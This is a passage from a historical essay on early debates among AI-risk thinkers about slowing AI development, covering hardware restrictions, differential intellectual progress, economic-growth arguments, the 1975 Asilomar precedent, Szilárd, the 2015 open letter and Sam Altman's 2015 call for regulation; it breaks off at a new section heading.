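Berglas had read Yudkowsky and called Friendly AI "probably just wishful thinking". He believed that evolution would favour whichever AI was best at taking over the world. This is a weak argument against an AI that could prevent rivals from appearing, because evolution needs competitors to select from. His better reply was that limiting hardware would not prevent anyone from working on Friendly AI: "It just gives us more time." Yudkowsky had good reason to want that time, given his own view of faster computers, though he had been lukewarm about hardware controls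 in 2008.

Berglas guessed that his ban might delay disaster by a few decades or centuries. A footnote in *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Sotala and Yampolskiy's report that he later stopped believing anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

### Gwern's figures on chip factories

Gwern Branwen, who wrote that essay, thought of the idea independently and collected evidence on whether it could work. A new chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expected to spend at least $26 billion on a factory it planned to start in 2015, about as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Companies dropped out as costs rose, and while twenty manufacturers could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres.

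The factories were also easy to disrupt. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba plant dipped for about 0.07 seconds. The plant took two days to return to full operation, and world production of the flash memory it made fell by 7.5 per cent for the quarter. Floods in Thailand in October 2011 struck an area with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make hard drives. The price of storage had been halving every year, and Gwern estimated that the floods set this progress back by two years.

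He expected prices to resume their old rate of decline afterwards, but they did not. By August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes, less than half of the 79 he had predicted after the floods. This is relevant to the fear of a hardware overhang, which assumes that computing keeps improving during a pause or catches up quickly afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because mergers had also weakened competition, leaving only three hard drive manufacturers.

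Gwern thought a secret factory would be hard to hide, since a modern plant could use 60 megawatts of electricity and needed enormous, extremely clean buildings. In 2012 all the advanced plants were in countries allied with the United States. The slow spread of nuclear weapons also encouraged him. Only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima, although experts had once thought their spread was inevitable. The newer nuclear powers had mostly built crude bombs, which suggested to him that states can suppress the most advanced technology more easily than old, simple designs.

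Gwern was much more pessimistic about whether governments would act. The United States had chosen not to attack the Soviet nuclear programme when it alone had the bomb, and the danger then was far clearer than the danger from AI. He was therefore almost certain that no state would ever bomb chip factories to delay AGI. He thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement to regulate the factories, and a leading Chinese chip designer expected to catch up with Intel by about 2031.

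Gwern did not recommend slowing chips, and said he could not make the case that it was desirable. Slower chips would delay brain emulation more than an efficiently written AGI, making it more likely that AGI came first. Someone who feared AGI more than brain emulation might still want the delay, but would have to accept this effect.

### Yampolskiy's review boards

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who later wrote the survey with Sotala, wanted to restrict AGI research itself. In 2012 he argued that it was unethical, and compared it with human cloning and other research that governments ban or limit. He thought AGI could outcompete people at everything and so lead to their extinction. He also thought an AGI might be conscious, in which case experiments on it could make it suffer even if researchers kept it under perfect control.

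AI experts would sit on the review boards he proposed. The boards would approve work on limited systems, such as programs that sort mail or check spelling, and could refuse funding for work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI. Research on safety measures for AGI could be exempt.

The boards would have to tell the two kinds of work apart without a clear line between them. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected automation to create steady demand for more adaptable machines as companies ran out of jobs that narrow systems could do. A board might therefore see a long series of proposals, each only slightly more general than the last, with no obvious place to stop. It would also have little influence over a company that paid for its own research. A board could still refuse the clearest cases. Sotala, one of the institute's own researchers, moved some way towards the dissenters by supporting regulation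 in the survey.

### Refuted, ignored or few

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had already shown some sympathy for slowing AI. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he and Bill Hibbard discussed whether anyone could slow research on AI capabilities. Hibbard said it was impossible, because companies, investors, politicians, armies and medical researchers all wanted better AI. Muehlhauser thought it would be very difficult but "not impossible".

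Muehlhauser suggested persuading the few scientists doing the most promising work on AGI to stop, as Joseph Rotblat had when he left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. This might delay key ideas by years or decades. Muehlhauser also suggested that governments treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he warned that this could start an arms race. Hibbard still hoped for a political movement like those for civil rights, consumer safety and arms control, but Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated.

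The institute's writers had not refuted the case for restriction. Yudkowsky answered Hibbard at length, and the institute's writers found a serious fault in Hibbard's goal for AI. But they had no comparably strong answer to his proposed limit on computing power, and Muehlhauser conceded that some slowing was possible. The dissenters were few and agreed on very little. Hibbard thought a ban was impossible, de Garis was building the machines he warned about, and Berglas lost faith in his own plan. McKibben's readers were mostly worried about engineered children. Nobody united them behind one proposal, and in 2012 the movement Hibbard had been calling for since 2003 still did not exist.

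## Differential intellectual progress becomes the strategy (2011–2015)

While Hibbard waited for a political movement, the Singularity Institute adopted a policy that could in principle include slowing AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon named it *differential intellectual progress* in their 2012 paper, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They defined it as prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this meant work on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety should outpace work on AI capabilities, so that people would develop safe superhuman AI before any other kind.

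In 2002 Bostrom had compared whole technologies, such as vaccines and engineered germs. Muehlhauser and Salamon applied the same idea within one field and counted philosophy as part of the progress. Their examples of practical choices were whether to encourage brain emulation and whether to help fund AI safety research. They argued that uncertainty about when AI would arrive did not justify avoiding such choices, because doing nothing is also a choice.

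*Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains why early AI risk thinkers saw general progress in AI as a problem. Friendly AI requires both AGI and a theory of Friendliness, whereas unfriendly AI requires only AGI. A discovery that brings AGI closer therefore helps a careless project more than a careful one, which still has to develop the theory.

One reader commenting on *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon, Intelligence Explosion* hoped that market forces would have much the same effect, since few customers except perhaps armies would buy unsafe machines. The reader also warned that people who held back AI research unilaterally might lose the initiative to others, and that worldwide coordination might come too late. This is a fair objection to slowing AI in one place, but not to funding safety research, which needs nobody else's consent.

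### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

Yudkowsky's *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (June 2013) went much further than safety funding. He had grown up believing that economic growth was one of the best things for people, and he still thought so for a world without AGI. But he now suspected that growth made the end of the world more likely.

His argument depended on how researchers can divide up their work. Adding people speeds up *parallel* work, where many can work on different parts at once, but does little for *serial* work, where each insight depends on the one before. Yudkowsky expected Friendly AI to need a long series of mathematical insights, especially into how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals. He thought people could more easily build an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, and that it would benefit more from brute computing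 power. A richer world has more researchers and better computers, so it would speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work. He wanted the deadline to fall in 2055 instead of 2035.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose that unsafe AGI takes 10,000 researcher-years of work, which any number of people can share, and that 200 people are working on it at the start. Their number grows at the same rate as the economy, *g*. They finish after *t* years, where

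(1 + *g*)^*t* = 1 + 50 × *g*.

Suppose also that a theory of Friendliness takes 35 steps, each of which takes a year however many people work on it.

| Growth per year | Unsafe AGI arrives after | Safety theory is ready after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 years | 35 years | Safety is 15 years early |
| 1% | 41 years | 35 years | Safety is 6 years early |
| 2% | 35 years | 35 years | A tie |
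| 4% | 28 years | 35 years | Safety is 7 years late |

The result changes if safety researchers can also divide their work among themselves. Suppose the safety theory takes 350 researcher-years, and the number of researchers starts at ten and grows with the economy. Faster growth then brings both dates forward, but the safety theory is finished first at every growth rate. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on a real difference in how easily the two kinds of work can be divided. One reader doubted that the difference was large, because institutions such as peer review already help people divide work that looks serial. The reader also thought a richer society might spend a larger share of its wealth on safety, because safety is a luxury in the short term.

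Wei Dai, who had opposed the institute's plan to build Friendly AI itself, gave a different reason for wanting slower growth. In his example, from the comments on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 and receives one. Unfriendly AI is finished in 100 years without growth, or in about 35 if both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year. In both cases Friendly AI has received only 100 of its 2,000 units by then, so slower growth helps only if people use the extra years to change their priorities.

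Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a delay would increase the danger, because computers would keep improving while AI research stood still. A slower economy would hold back computers too, so this is compatible with his 2013 argument that a slower arrival would be safer. But in 2001 he had said little about what safety researchers might do with more time. By 2013 Yudkowsky, one of the best-known sceptics of bans, thought time was what safety researchers needed most.

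He did not campaign for slower growth. In a note added to the post, he wrote that trying to slow the world economy would probably have very small effects, and that many ways of doing it were risky. He asked instead whether a good person should avoid chances to speed growth up. He had thought of publishing some ideas for raising growth, such as a network of electric robotic cars, but was reluctant to promote anything that would make everyone worse off if it succeeded.

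### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a graduate student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, thought Yudkowsky's argument relied on too many uncertain claims. He listed five:

- Whether the first powerful AI is friendly matters more than anything else for future welfare.
- This will be settled quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The result depends mainly on having a theory of how to keep an AI's goals stable.
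- The main difficulty in developing that theory, compared with unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
- An extra 1 per cent of economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how far AI researchers work in parallel.

Christiano thought nobody could defend a probability above one half for any of these five claims, and he put the chance that all were true at less than 1 per cent. He estimated that a 1 per cent rise in economic productivity would make the future 0.00002 per cent worse by this route, so little that almost any other effect of growth would outweigh it.

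Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. He considered the second claim irrelevant, combined the third and fourth, and gave odds between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 for what remained. Multiplying his odds gives a probability of roughly 50 to 66 per cent. He added that a small effect can still be the most important one if no larger effect works in the other direction.

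Christiano thought larger effects did exist. Growth speeds up most things people are trying to do, including education and better government, more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world might therefore have fewer wars before it reached AGI. Yudkowsky asked how reaching AGI sooner, with less time to think, would help people make better decisions about AI.

Much of their disagreement was about the first-mover effect. The state of safety theory matters a great deal if a single AI may suddenly decide everyone's future, but peace and competent government matter more if many people influence the outcome over a longer period. The debate did not settle the question, but Yudkowsky wrote that it had made both him and Dai less sure of a conclusion they had considered obvious.

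### Tomasik's version

In October 2013 Brian Tomasik proposed a broader policy in an essay now published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He wanted society to become wiser and more cooperative before it acquired more powerful technology, so he recommended promoting the social sciences, a liberal-arts education, international institutions and a concern for people in other countries. Since his main aim was to reduce suffering, he said he would replace "risk" with "suffering" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition.

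Tomasik asked readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had rapidly come close to building AGI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he doubted they could have matched the wisdom people gained over the following centuries. He compared this to the growth of crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

Tomasik saw that growth could also make people wiser, since rich countries tend to be more peaceful and democratic. But these benefits seemed to depend on how rich people were rather than how quickly they got rich. If AGI arrives when the world reaches a particular level of wealth, people will be equally rich at that point whether growth was fast or slow, so the question is which path would leave them wiser by then. Tomasik tended to favour the slower one but called the overall effect of growth unclear. Carl Shulman had pointed out to him that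 if slow growth led to wars and the wars led to an AI arms race, AI would arrive sooner.

Tomasik also considered what would happen if the United States slowed its technology and China did not. He thought it might be slightly worse for China to control the future, because he believed its government was more authoritarian and showed less concern for animals. But he guessed that the pace of technology worldwide mattered much more. Most civilian technology spreads across borders, and slower American military research would probably put less pressure on other countries. This was an unusual reply to the common claim that one country's restraint only helps its rivals. He worried about slowing only the thoughtful people within a society, and hoped that people in every country would come to see the need for reflection.

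### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom defended the policy most fully in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He responded to the claim that restricting research is futile because somebody else will do it. He noticed that scientists often say this about funding cuts but hardly ever about funding increases, even though the same reasoning implies that a government could save money by leaving the work to others.

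He suggested that national self-interest might explain the double standard. Suppose a technology gives its inventors a small benefit but does greater harm to the whole world. A country that expects others to develop it anyway will suffer the harm whatever it does, so it may as well take the benefit. If every country reasons this way, they will develop the technology because each expects the others to.

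Bostrom was willing to accept much of the premise. His *technological completion conjecture* holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological efforts "effectively cease". He gave two reasons why this does not make control futile. Those efforts might cease, for example after a catastrophe. Even if a technology is certain to arrive, people can still affect when it arrives, who develops it and under what conditions. The first of the five claims behind the case against a halt, that someone will build AGI, is therefore not an argument against delaying it.

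Bostrom had also become less eager for speed. In 2003 he had wanted people to build superintelligence as soon as they could do so with great care. Now he gave "several quite strong reasons" to expect the danger to decline over several decades. Researchers had only recently recognised the problem of controlling superintelligence, and had found most of their best ideas in roughly the past decade. If the problem was very hard, they might keep making progress for a century or more. More time might also bring less war, better cooperation between countries and clearer thinking about risk. He still wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but thought that if it did, it might not matter whether it came early.

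He distinguished two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. A *state risk* comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows with time. For example, the longer people live on Earth, the more likely an asteroid is to hit them. A *step risk* comes from making a particular transition, such as creating superintelligence, and ends once the transition is over. A faster transition is not necessarily safer, just as running twice as fast across a minefield does not halve the danger. Delaying a transition may reduce its step risk by allowing more time to prepare, but it also prolongs exposure to state risks.

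Suppose, with invented figures, that creating superintelligence in 50 years carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction, and that waiting another 50 years would cut this to 20 per cent. If *x* is the yearly risk from everything else, waiting improves the chance of survival when

(1 − *x*)⁵⁰ × 0.80 > 0.70,

so *x* has to be below about 0.27 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, waiting raises the chance of surviving the whole period from about 67 to 72 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year, it lowers the chance from about 54 to 48 per cent.

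Deciding what to speed up was also difficult. Sandberg had wanted to hurry brain emulation, but Bostrom warned that the necessary research might first lead to *neuromorphic* AI. Such AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person's mind, and he thought it could be less safe than emulation.

### How much the order matters and whether anyone can predict it

Christiano had criticised the argument about growth, but in 2014 he defended the view that the order in which people make progress matters, calling differential progress an order of magnitude more important than progress in general. He expected economic and technological growth to reach its limits long before humanity's history was over. He thought that if everything sped up, people would face the same dangers sooner, with about the same means of dealing with them. Changing how fast people solve problems relative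 to how fast they create them could affect the whole future.

A reader objected that people know how to speed up progress but have no reliable way to change its direction, or to tell whether a change is for the better. The reader also thought faster progress would help against outside threats such as asteroids. Christiano put the yearly risk from such threats at less than 0.01 per cent, so he thought bringing progress forward by a year would do very little to protect against them. To change the direction of progress, he favoured research on better institutions and decision-making, which he thought would be useful even without a detailed forecast.

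GiveWell's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* starts from the opposite position and argues that faster development improves humanity's chances of a very bright future. In September 2015 Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before joining GiveWell, examined AI separately in GiveWell's *Differential technological development*. He built a simple model from a survey of people at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Their median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points.

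Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. He assumed that a safe advanced AI would make the remaining risk negligible, so getting it a year sooner would avoid about 0.165 points of risk. Having a year less to prepare would cancel this gain if it raised the risk from AI by 3.29 per cent, from 5 to about 5.165 points.

In Beckstead's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 points. Each year of preparation would then reduce the risk by 0.125 points, less than the 0.165 gained by hurrying, so faster AI would reduce the total risk. If 15 years of research were enough to halve the risk from AI, each year would reduce it by about 0.167 points, and hurrying would very slightly increase the total risk.

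The result also depends heavily on how large the risk from AI is compared with the other risks. In the 20-year example, each year of hurry raises the risk from AI by 2.5 per cent of its original value. The table compares this rise with the one that would cancel the benefit of hurrying.

| Risk from AI ÷ all other risks | Rise that cancels one year's benefit | Effect of hurrying in the 20-year example |
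|---|---|---|
| 0.36 (the survey) | 3.29% | Safer |
| 1 | 1.18% | More dangerous |
| 3 | 0.39% | More dangerous |
| 10 | 0.12% | More dangerous |

The model's answer changes when AI is slightly less than half as dangerous as everything else combined. Tomasik commented that he would put the ratio close to 10, so under the model he should still oppose speeding up AI. People who believed AGI was the greatest danger of the century had good reason to want it to arrive later, even if they accepted the rest of Beckstead's assumptions.

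Beckstead had little confidence in the survey figures and listed many things the model left out. For example, if AI would arrive in 2050 and advanced nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward would not further reduce the danger from nanotechnology. Faster AI might also change which country developed it first. GiveWell considered its ability to predict such effects "highly limited" and continued to presume that technological progress was good unless it found a strong reason to think otherwise. This uncertainty is a serious objection to managing the order of many technologies in detail, but a weaker one to funding AI safety research, which very probably helps however other technologies develop.

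### What they sped up and what they left alone

In practice, the institute concentrated on the safety half of the policy. It took the name MIRI in 2013 and turned to mathematical research, holding workshops on problems it expected the designers of a Friendly AI to face. One was stable self-improvement, which Yudkowsky had discussed in his post on growth. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will also rely on proofs, so the first AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The AI might then be able to approve only successors that reason in weaker systems than its own. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, along with some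 partial ways around it.

Under Muehlhauser and Salamon's policy, such work was meant to help people make AI safe without teaching them much about how to build it. A small group could do this work without anyone's permission. In Yudkowsky's 2008 terms, it was a local strategy, while slowing AI was a majoritarian one.

They did much less to slow anything down. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had discussed slowing research or hardware development, but neither they nor Yudkowsky organised a campaign to cut funding for AI research or to regulate it. Sandberg and four co-authors later noted that people had written a good deal about the policy, but within a limited community.

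They gave several reasons for this restraint. Yudkowsky expected attempts to slow growth to achieve very little, and Bostrom predicted "a howl of opposition" from researchers if a policymaker cut their funding. Tomasik thought direct work like MIRI's was probably worth more per dollar than broad efforts to make society wiser. These are reasons to expect slowing AI to be difficult or inefficient, which is a much weaker claim than the 2001 claim that it would be harmful. Nobody seems to have compared the losses from delaying AGI by a year with the value of the research people could do in that year.

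Yudkowsky's own argument made this comparison important. In the illustration of serial work, with growth at 2 per cent, doubling the number of safety researchers would not produce their theory any sooner. Halving the initial number of people working on unsafe AGI would delay its arrival from year 35 to about year 55. If safety research was as serial as he thought, starting early made sense, but after that, extra time would help more than extra researchers.

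## Public alarm, Asilomar and the founding of OpenAI (2009–2015)

To slow other people's work on AGI, the institute would have needed support from many people who had never heard of the danger, but it made little attempt to win that support. Yudkowsky had warned in 2001 that public alarm would lead to panic and unworkable laws, and over the next decade he and others gave further reasons for caution.

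### Why the institute did not campaign

One reason was that warning people about AGI also tells them how valuable it would be. In his 2009 paper on information hazards, Bostrom used the term *attention hazard* for the danger of drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one already public. In 2013, Tomasik reported the worry that talk of a race might lead governments to start one. The same worry applies to companies.

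Yudkowsky also doubted that many people would do anything useful. On 27 October 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, the Stanford computer science student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues and take useful action, but Yudkowsky said it was hard. In the transcript, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, that he did not expect this to change, and that MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it".

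He had little hope of approaching an AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its system safe, because he thought the project would need to have been much more concerned with safety from the start. Muehlhauser said he had moved from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013, partly because nobody else would do the technical work and partly because academics were more interested in it.

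Yudkowsky could expect both indifference and panic without contradicting himself, because a public that is hard to rally might still frighten easily. But he had no example of a public warning about AGI that had produced either reaction.

People who worked on AI safety also had little to ask for. *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (Freitas-Groff, 2017) reported that most of them still thought only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. One reason they gave was that nobody yet knew how to program a safe AI. That justifies not campaigning for a particular safety standard, but it is a poor reason not to campaign for a delay, since the lack of a safe design was the main reason for wanting one.

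### The Asilomar meeting of 1975

For scientists who hoped to avoid outside control, the favourite precedent was the conference on recombinant DNA that molecular biologists held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford had joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg eventually dropped the plan after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected.

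At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make such molecules, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. David Baltimore, who later helped organise the Asilomar meeting, recalled in a talk published by NIH (2022) that scientists had begun to imagine dangerous plasmids, small loops of DNA that could spread by themselves and carry genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer.

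In July 1974, a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of the experiments. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, wrote in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that everyone observed the moratorium, although nobody enforced it and some scientists disagreed with it. The Asilomar meeting ended it about seven months later. The organisers recommended stricter precautions for riskier experiments and ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Companies followed them too, though they did not have to.

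Participants and critics agree that many of the scientists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating their work. These scientists largely succeeded. Congress took an interest in banning the research, but no further federal regulation followed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own ban and then replaced it with a review board of mostly non-scientists.

### The AI panel of 2009

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the long-term future of the field. According to AAAI, the panel's remit included the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI, whether researchers needed guidelines, and whether policies should constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009.

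The co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, summarised the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that discussed these subjects suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". The co-chairs did not explain why scientists were comfortable. Some panellists still wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and study how likely one was, and the panel supported work on verifying what complex systems might do.

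Two other groups considered nearer-term problems, such as malicious software that learns about its victims and liability for serious mistakes by autonomous systems.

Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to reflect, but also for its symbolism. They wanted their report to be as clear and readable as the one biologists produced there in 1975. But the biologists had met during a moratorium, after a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers described their progress as somewhat disappointing. The panel therefore adopted the biologists' idea of scientific responsibility, but not their pause in research.

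The panel and Yudkowsky both wanted to avoid public alarm, the panel because it thought the danger was small and Yudkowsky because he thought it was so great that a clumsy response would be disastrous. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he saw a change among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

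### What Grace learned from Asilomar

Grace asked how closely the Asilomar case resembled efforts to prepare for AI, how successful it was, and what else people could learn from it. After talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, she chose six features that seemed to make AI safety work unpromising. If people had overcome these difficulties before, the work would look less hopeless.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Grace's comparison with AI |
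|---|---|---|
| Novelty | New organisms, but with precedents in mutants and introduced species | AI risk is probably more novel |
| Little concern among leading scientists | Many were concerned, though others disagreed | AI researchers seldom lead work on AI risk |
| Complexity | Speculative arguments across several disciplines | Neither is obviously more complex |
| Narrowly useful response | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety | Hard to compare |
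| Little feedback | People could not easily recall an escaped organism | Similar |
| Action 15 years or more ahead | No, the experiments were already possible | The biggest difference |

The case gives little support for early action, because the biologists were responding to experiments they could already do. Baltimore told Grace that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

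It is also hard to tell whether their precautions would have worked, because the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. In Grace's example, organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better safety halves the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches, but if a single escape destroys civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The disabled bacteria that scientists developed for the riskier work were also hardier than people believed.

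The moratorium is more useful evidence than the guidelines about whether a halt was feasible. Yudkowsky had classed any plan that needed everyone's cooperation as unworkable, but everyone cooperated with the moratorium. It helped that the biologists knew each other, that the signatories included many of the field's most eminent people, and that the journals and the academy lent support. But the biologists were giving up only three types of experiment, for a short time, and the committee had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that such a consensus would be harder to reach today, because competition and commercial pressure are more intense and the field is no longer small. AGI research in 2015 had all these disadvantages.

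Grace also found reasons to distrust scientists who regulate themselves. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. One of the working groups disagreed with the final recommendations, and the organisers refused to publish its view at length alongside them, perhaps because visible disagreement might have encouraged outsiders to take over regulation.

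Public pressure seems to have made the scientists more careful. On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to them and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. His talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Fear of clumsy laws also led the biologists to write better rules themselves. Berg thought the presence of many journalists had helped the meeting succeed, because with them there the meeting could not look like a secret deal. These details count against Yudkowsky's view that public attention would mostly do harm.

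Berg also believed that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw its commercial prospects. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies became involved. His reasoning supports raising the alarm early, and by 2015 large companies were already investing heavily in AI.

### Szilárd and the secrecy of fission

Grace's second study concerned the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw nuclear weapons years before anyone could build one. People had credited him with predicting a dangerous technology and successfully acting to reduce the risk, and Grace wanted to know whether this was true. Her conclusions appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015), published that October.

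Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, that it could produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that they could matter in the conflict with Germany. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. Patents usually make inventions public, so in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how Szilárd had expected one to help. Her report leaves open whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, but the patent did neither.

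He had more success when he asked other physicists not to publish. They withheld many sensitive results, but the effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. According to Grace, that paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Overall, Szilárd probably slowed the German project, but the delay may have mattered little because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for other reasons.

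This case fits the early AI risk thinkers' doubts much better than Asilomar does. The danger was real, secrecy required every leading laboratory to cooperate, and one refusal was enough to end it. AI Impacts lists Szilárd's patent among the relatively good examples of early action on a novel risk, but the patent is an example of an accurate forecast more than of an effective response.

The case also bears on the fear that warning governments starts a race. In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, who set up an advisory committee on uranium. Grace found no sign that the committee caused the American programme to accelerate later. Their warning thus seems to have done less to start the race than a technical paper that showed other physicists the bomb might work. Public warnings about AGI in 2014 contained no comparable discovery, so their effect on governments might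 have been small too.

### The warnings of 2014 and the open letter

In 2014 the warnings reached a much larger audience. That spring the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a joint article. In a passage quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), they compared AI to an alien civilisation that had announced it would arrive in a few decades, and complained that people were doing almost nothing to prepare. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. *Superintelligence FAQ* collects later warnings, including Hawking's statement that superintelligence could end the human race and Elon Musk's description of it as "our greatest existential threat".

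The Future of Life Institute, a new group that Tegmark helped found, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The organisers still feared publicity enough to keep journalists out. The institute's *AI conference* (2015) explained that they wanted candid discussion and that nobody could share a speaker's statements without permission. The LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* noted that they did not announce the meeting until it was over.

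The institute then published an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want. The signatories wanted to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and hoped for an end to disease and poverty. The letter does not call for stopping or slowing AI research, and it does not mention extinction.

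The letter's mild wording helped attract an unusually wide range of signatories. They included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Muehlhauser, Hibbard and Yampolskiy, but also the founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Facebook's head of AI research, and both co-chairs of the sceptical 2009 panel. Many of them would presumably have refused to sign a call for a halt. Newspapers and broadcasters around the world covered the letter, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *January 2015 Newsletter*).

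The hostile laws that Yudkowsky had feared in 2001 did not follow. Safety research gained money and respectability, much as Karnofsky and Amodei had expected in 2013. But this was a limited test, because the organisers aimed the letter at researchers, kept their conference private and asked for something that placed no burden on AI companies. It showed that people could discuss the danger openly without causing a panic, but not how the public would have reacted to a campaign for a ban.

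### Sam Altman's case for regulation

Sam Altman, the president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups, was among those who took the warnings seriously. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published in early 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

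In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published a week later in early March, Altman asked the United States and every other government to regulate the development of machine intelligence. He wanted a new agency to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked. Beyond a certain point, the law might require developers to use computers with no network connection, submit parts of their software to outside review, and have a person approve each step of self-improvement. Groups that complied would receive generous research funding. Altman thought these safeguards would prevent only accidental errors but were worth trying.

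He also rejected several of the usual arguments against regulation. He doubted that "a little bit of regulation" would let other countries overcome American companies' huge lead. A lone programmer in a garage might succeed, but he thought a well-funded group of very able people was more likely to. Himself a prominent technology investor, he argued that such a group would need investors, and that most investment firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. Hibbard had similarly argued in 2003 that outlaws would lack resources.

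Altman also proposed that the first superhuman machine follow a rule, borrowed from Isaac Asimov, against causing humanity any direct or indirect harm, and that it detect rival machines but take no action against them. He admitted that nobody knew how to implement this. The proposal was close to the mistake Yudkowsky had expected lawmakers to make. A government could have adopted Altman's plan to monitor companies without the Asimov rule.

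Altman thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. So some of the people who had discussed MIRI's strategy in 2013 were advising on a public call for regulation less than 18 months later.

### From the email to OpenAI

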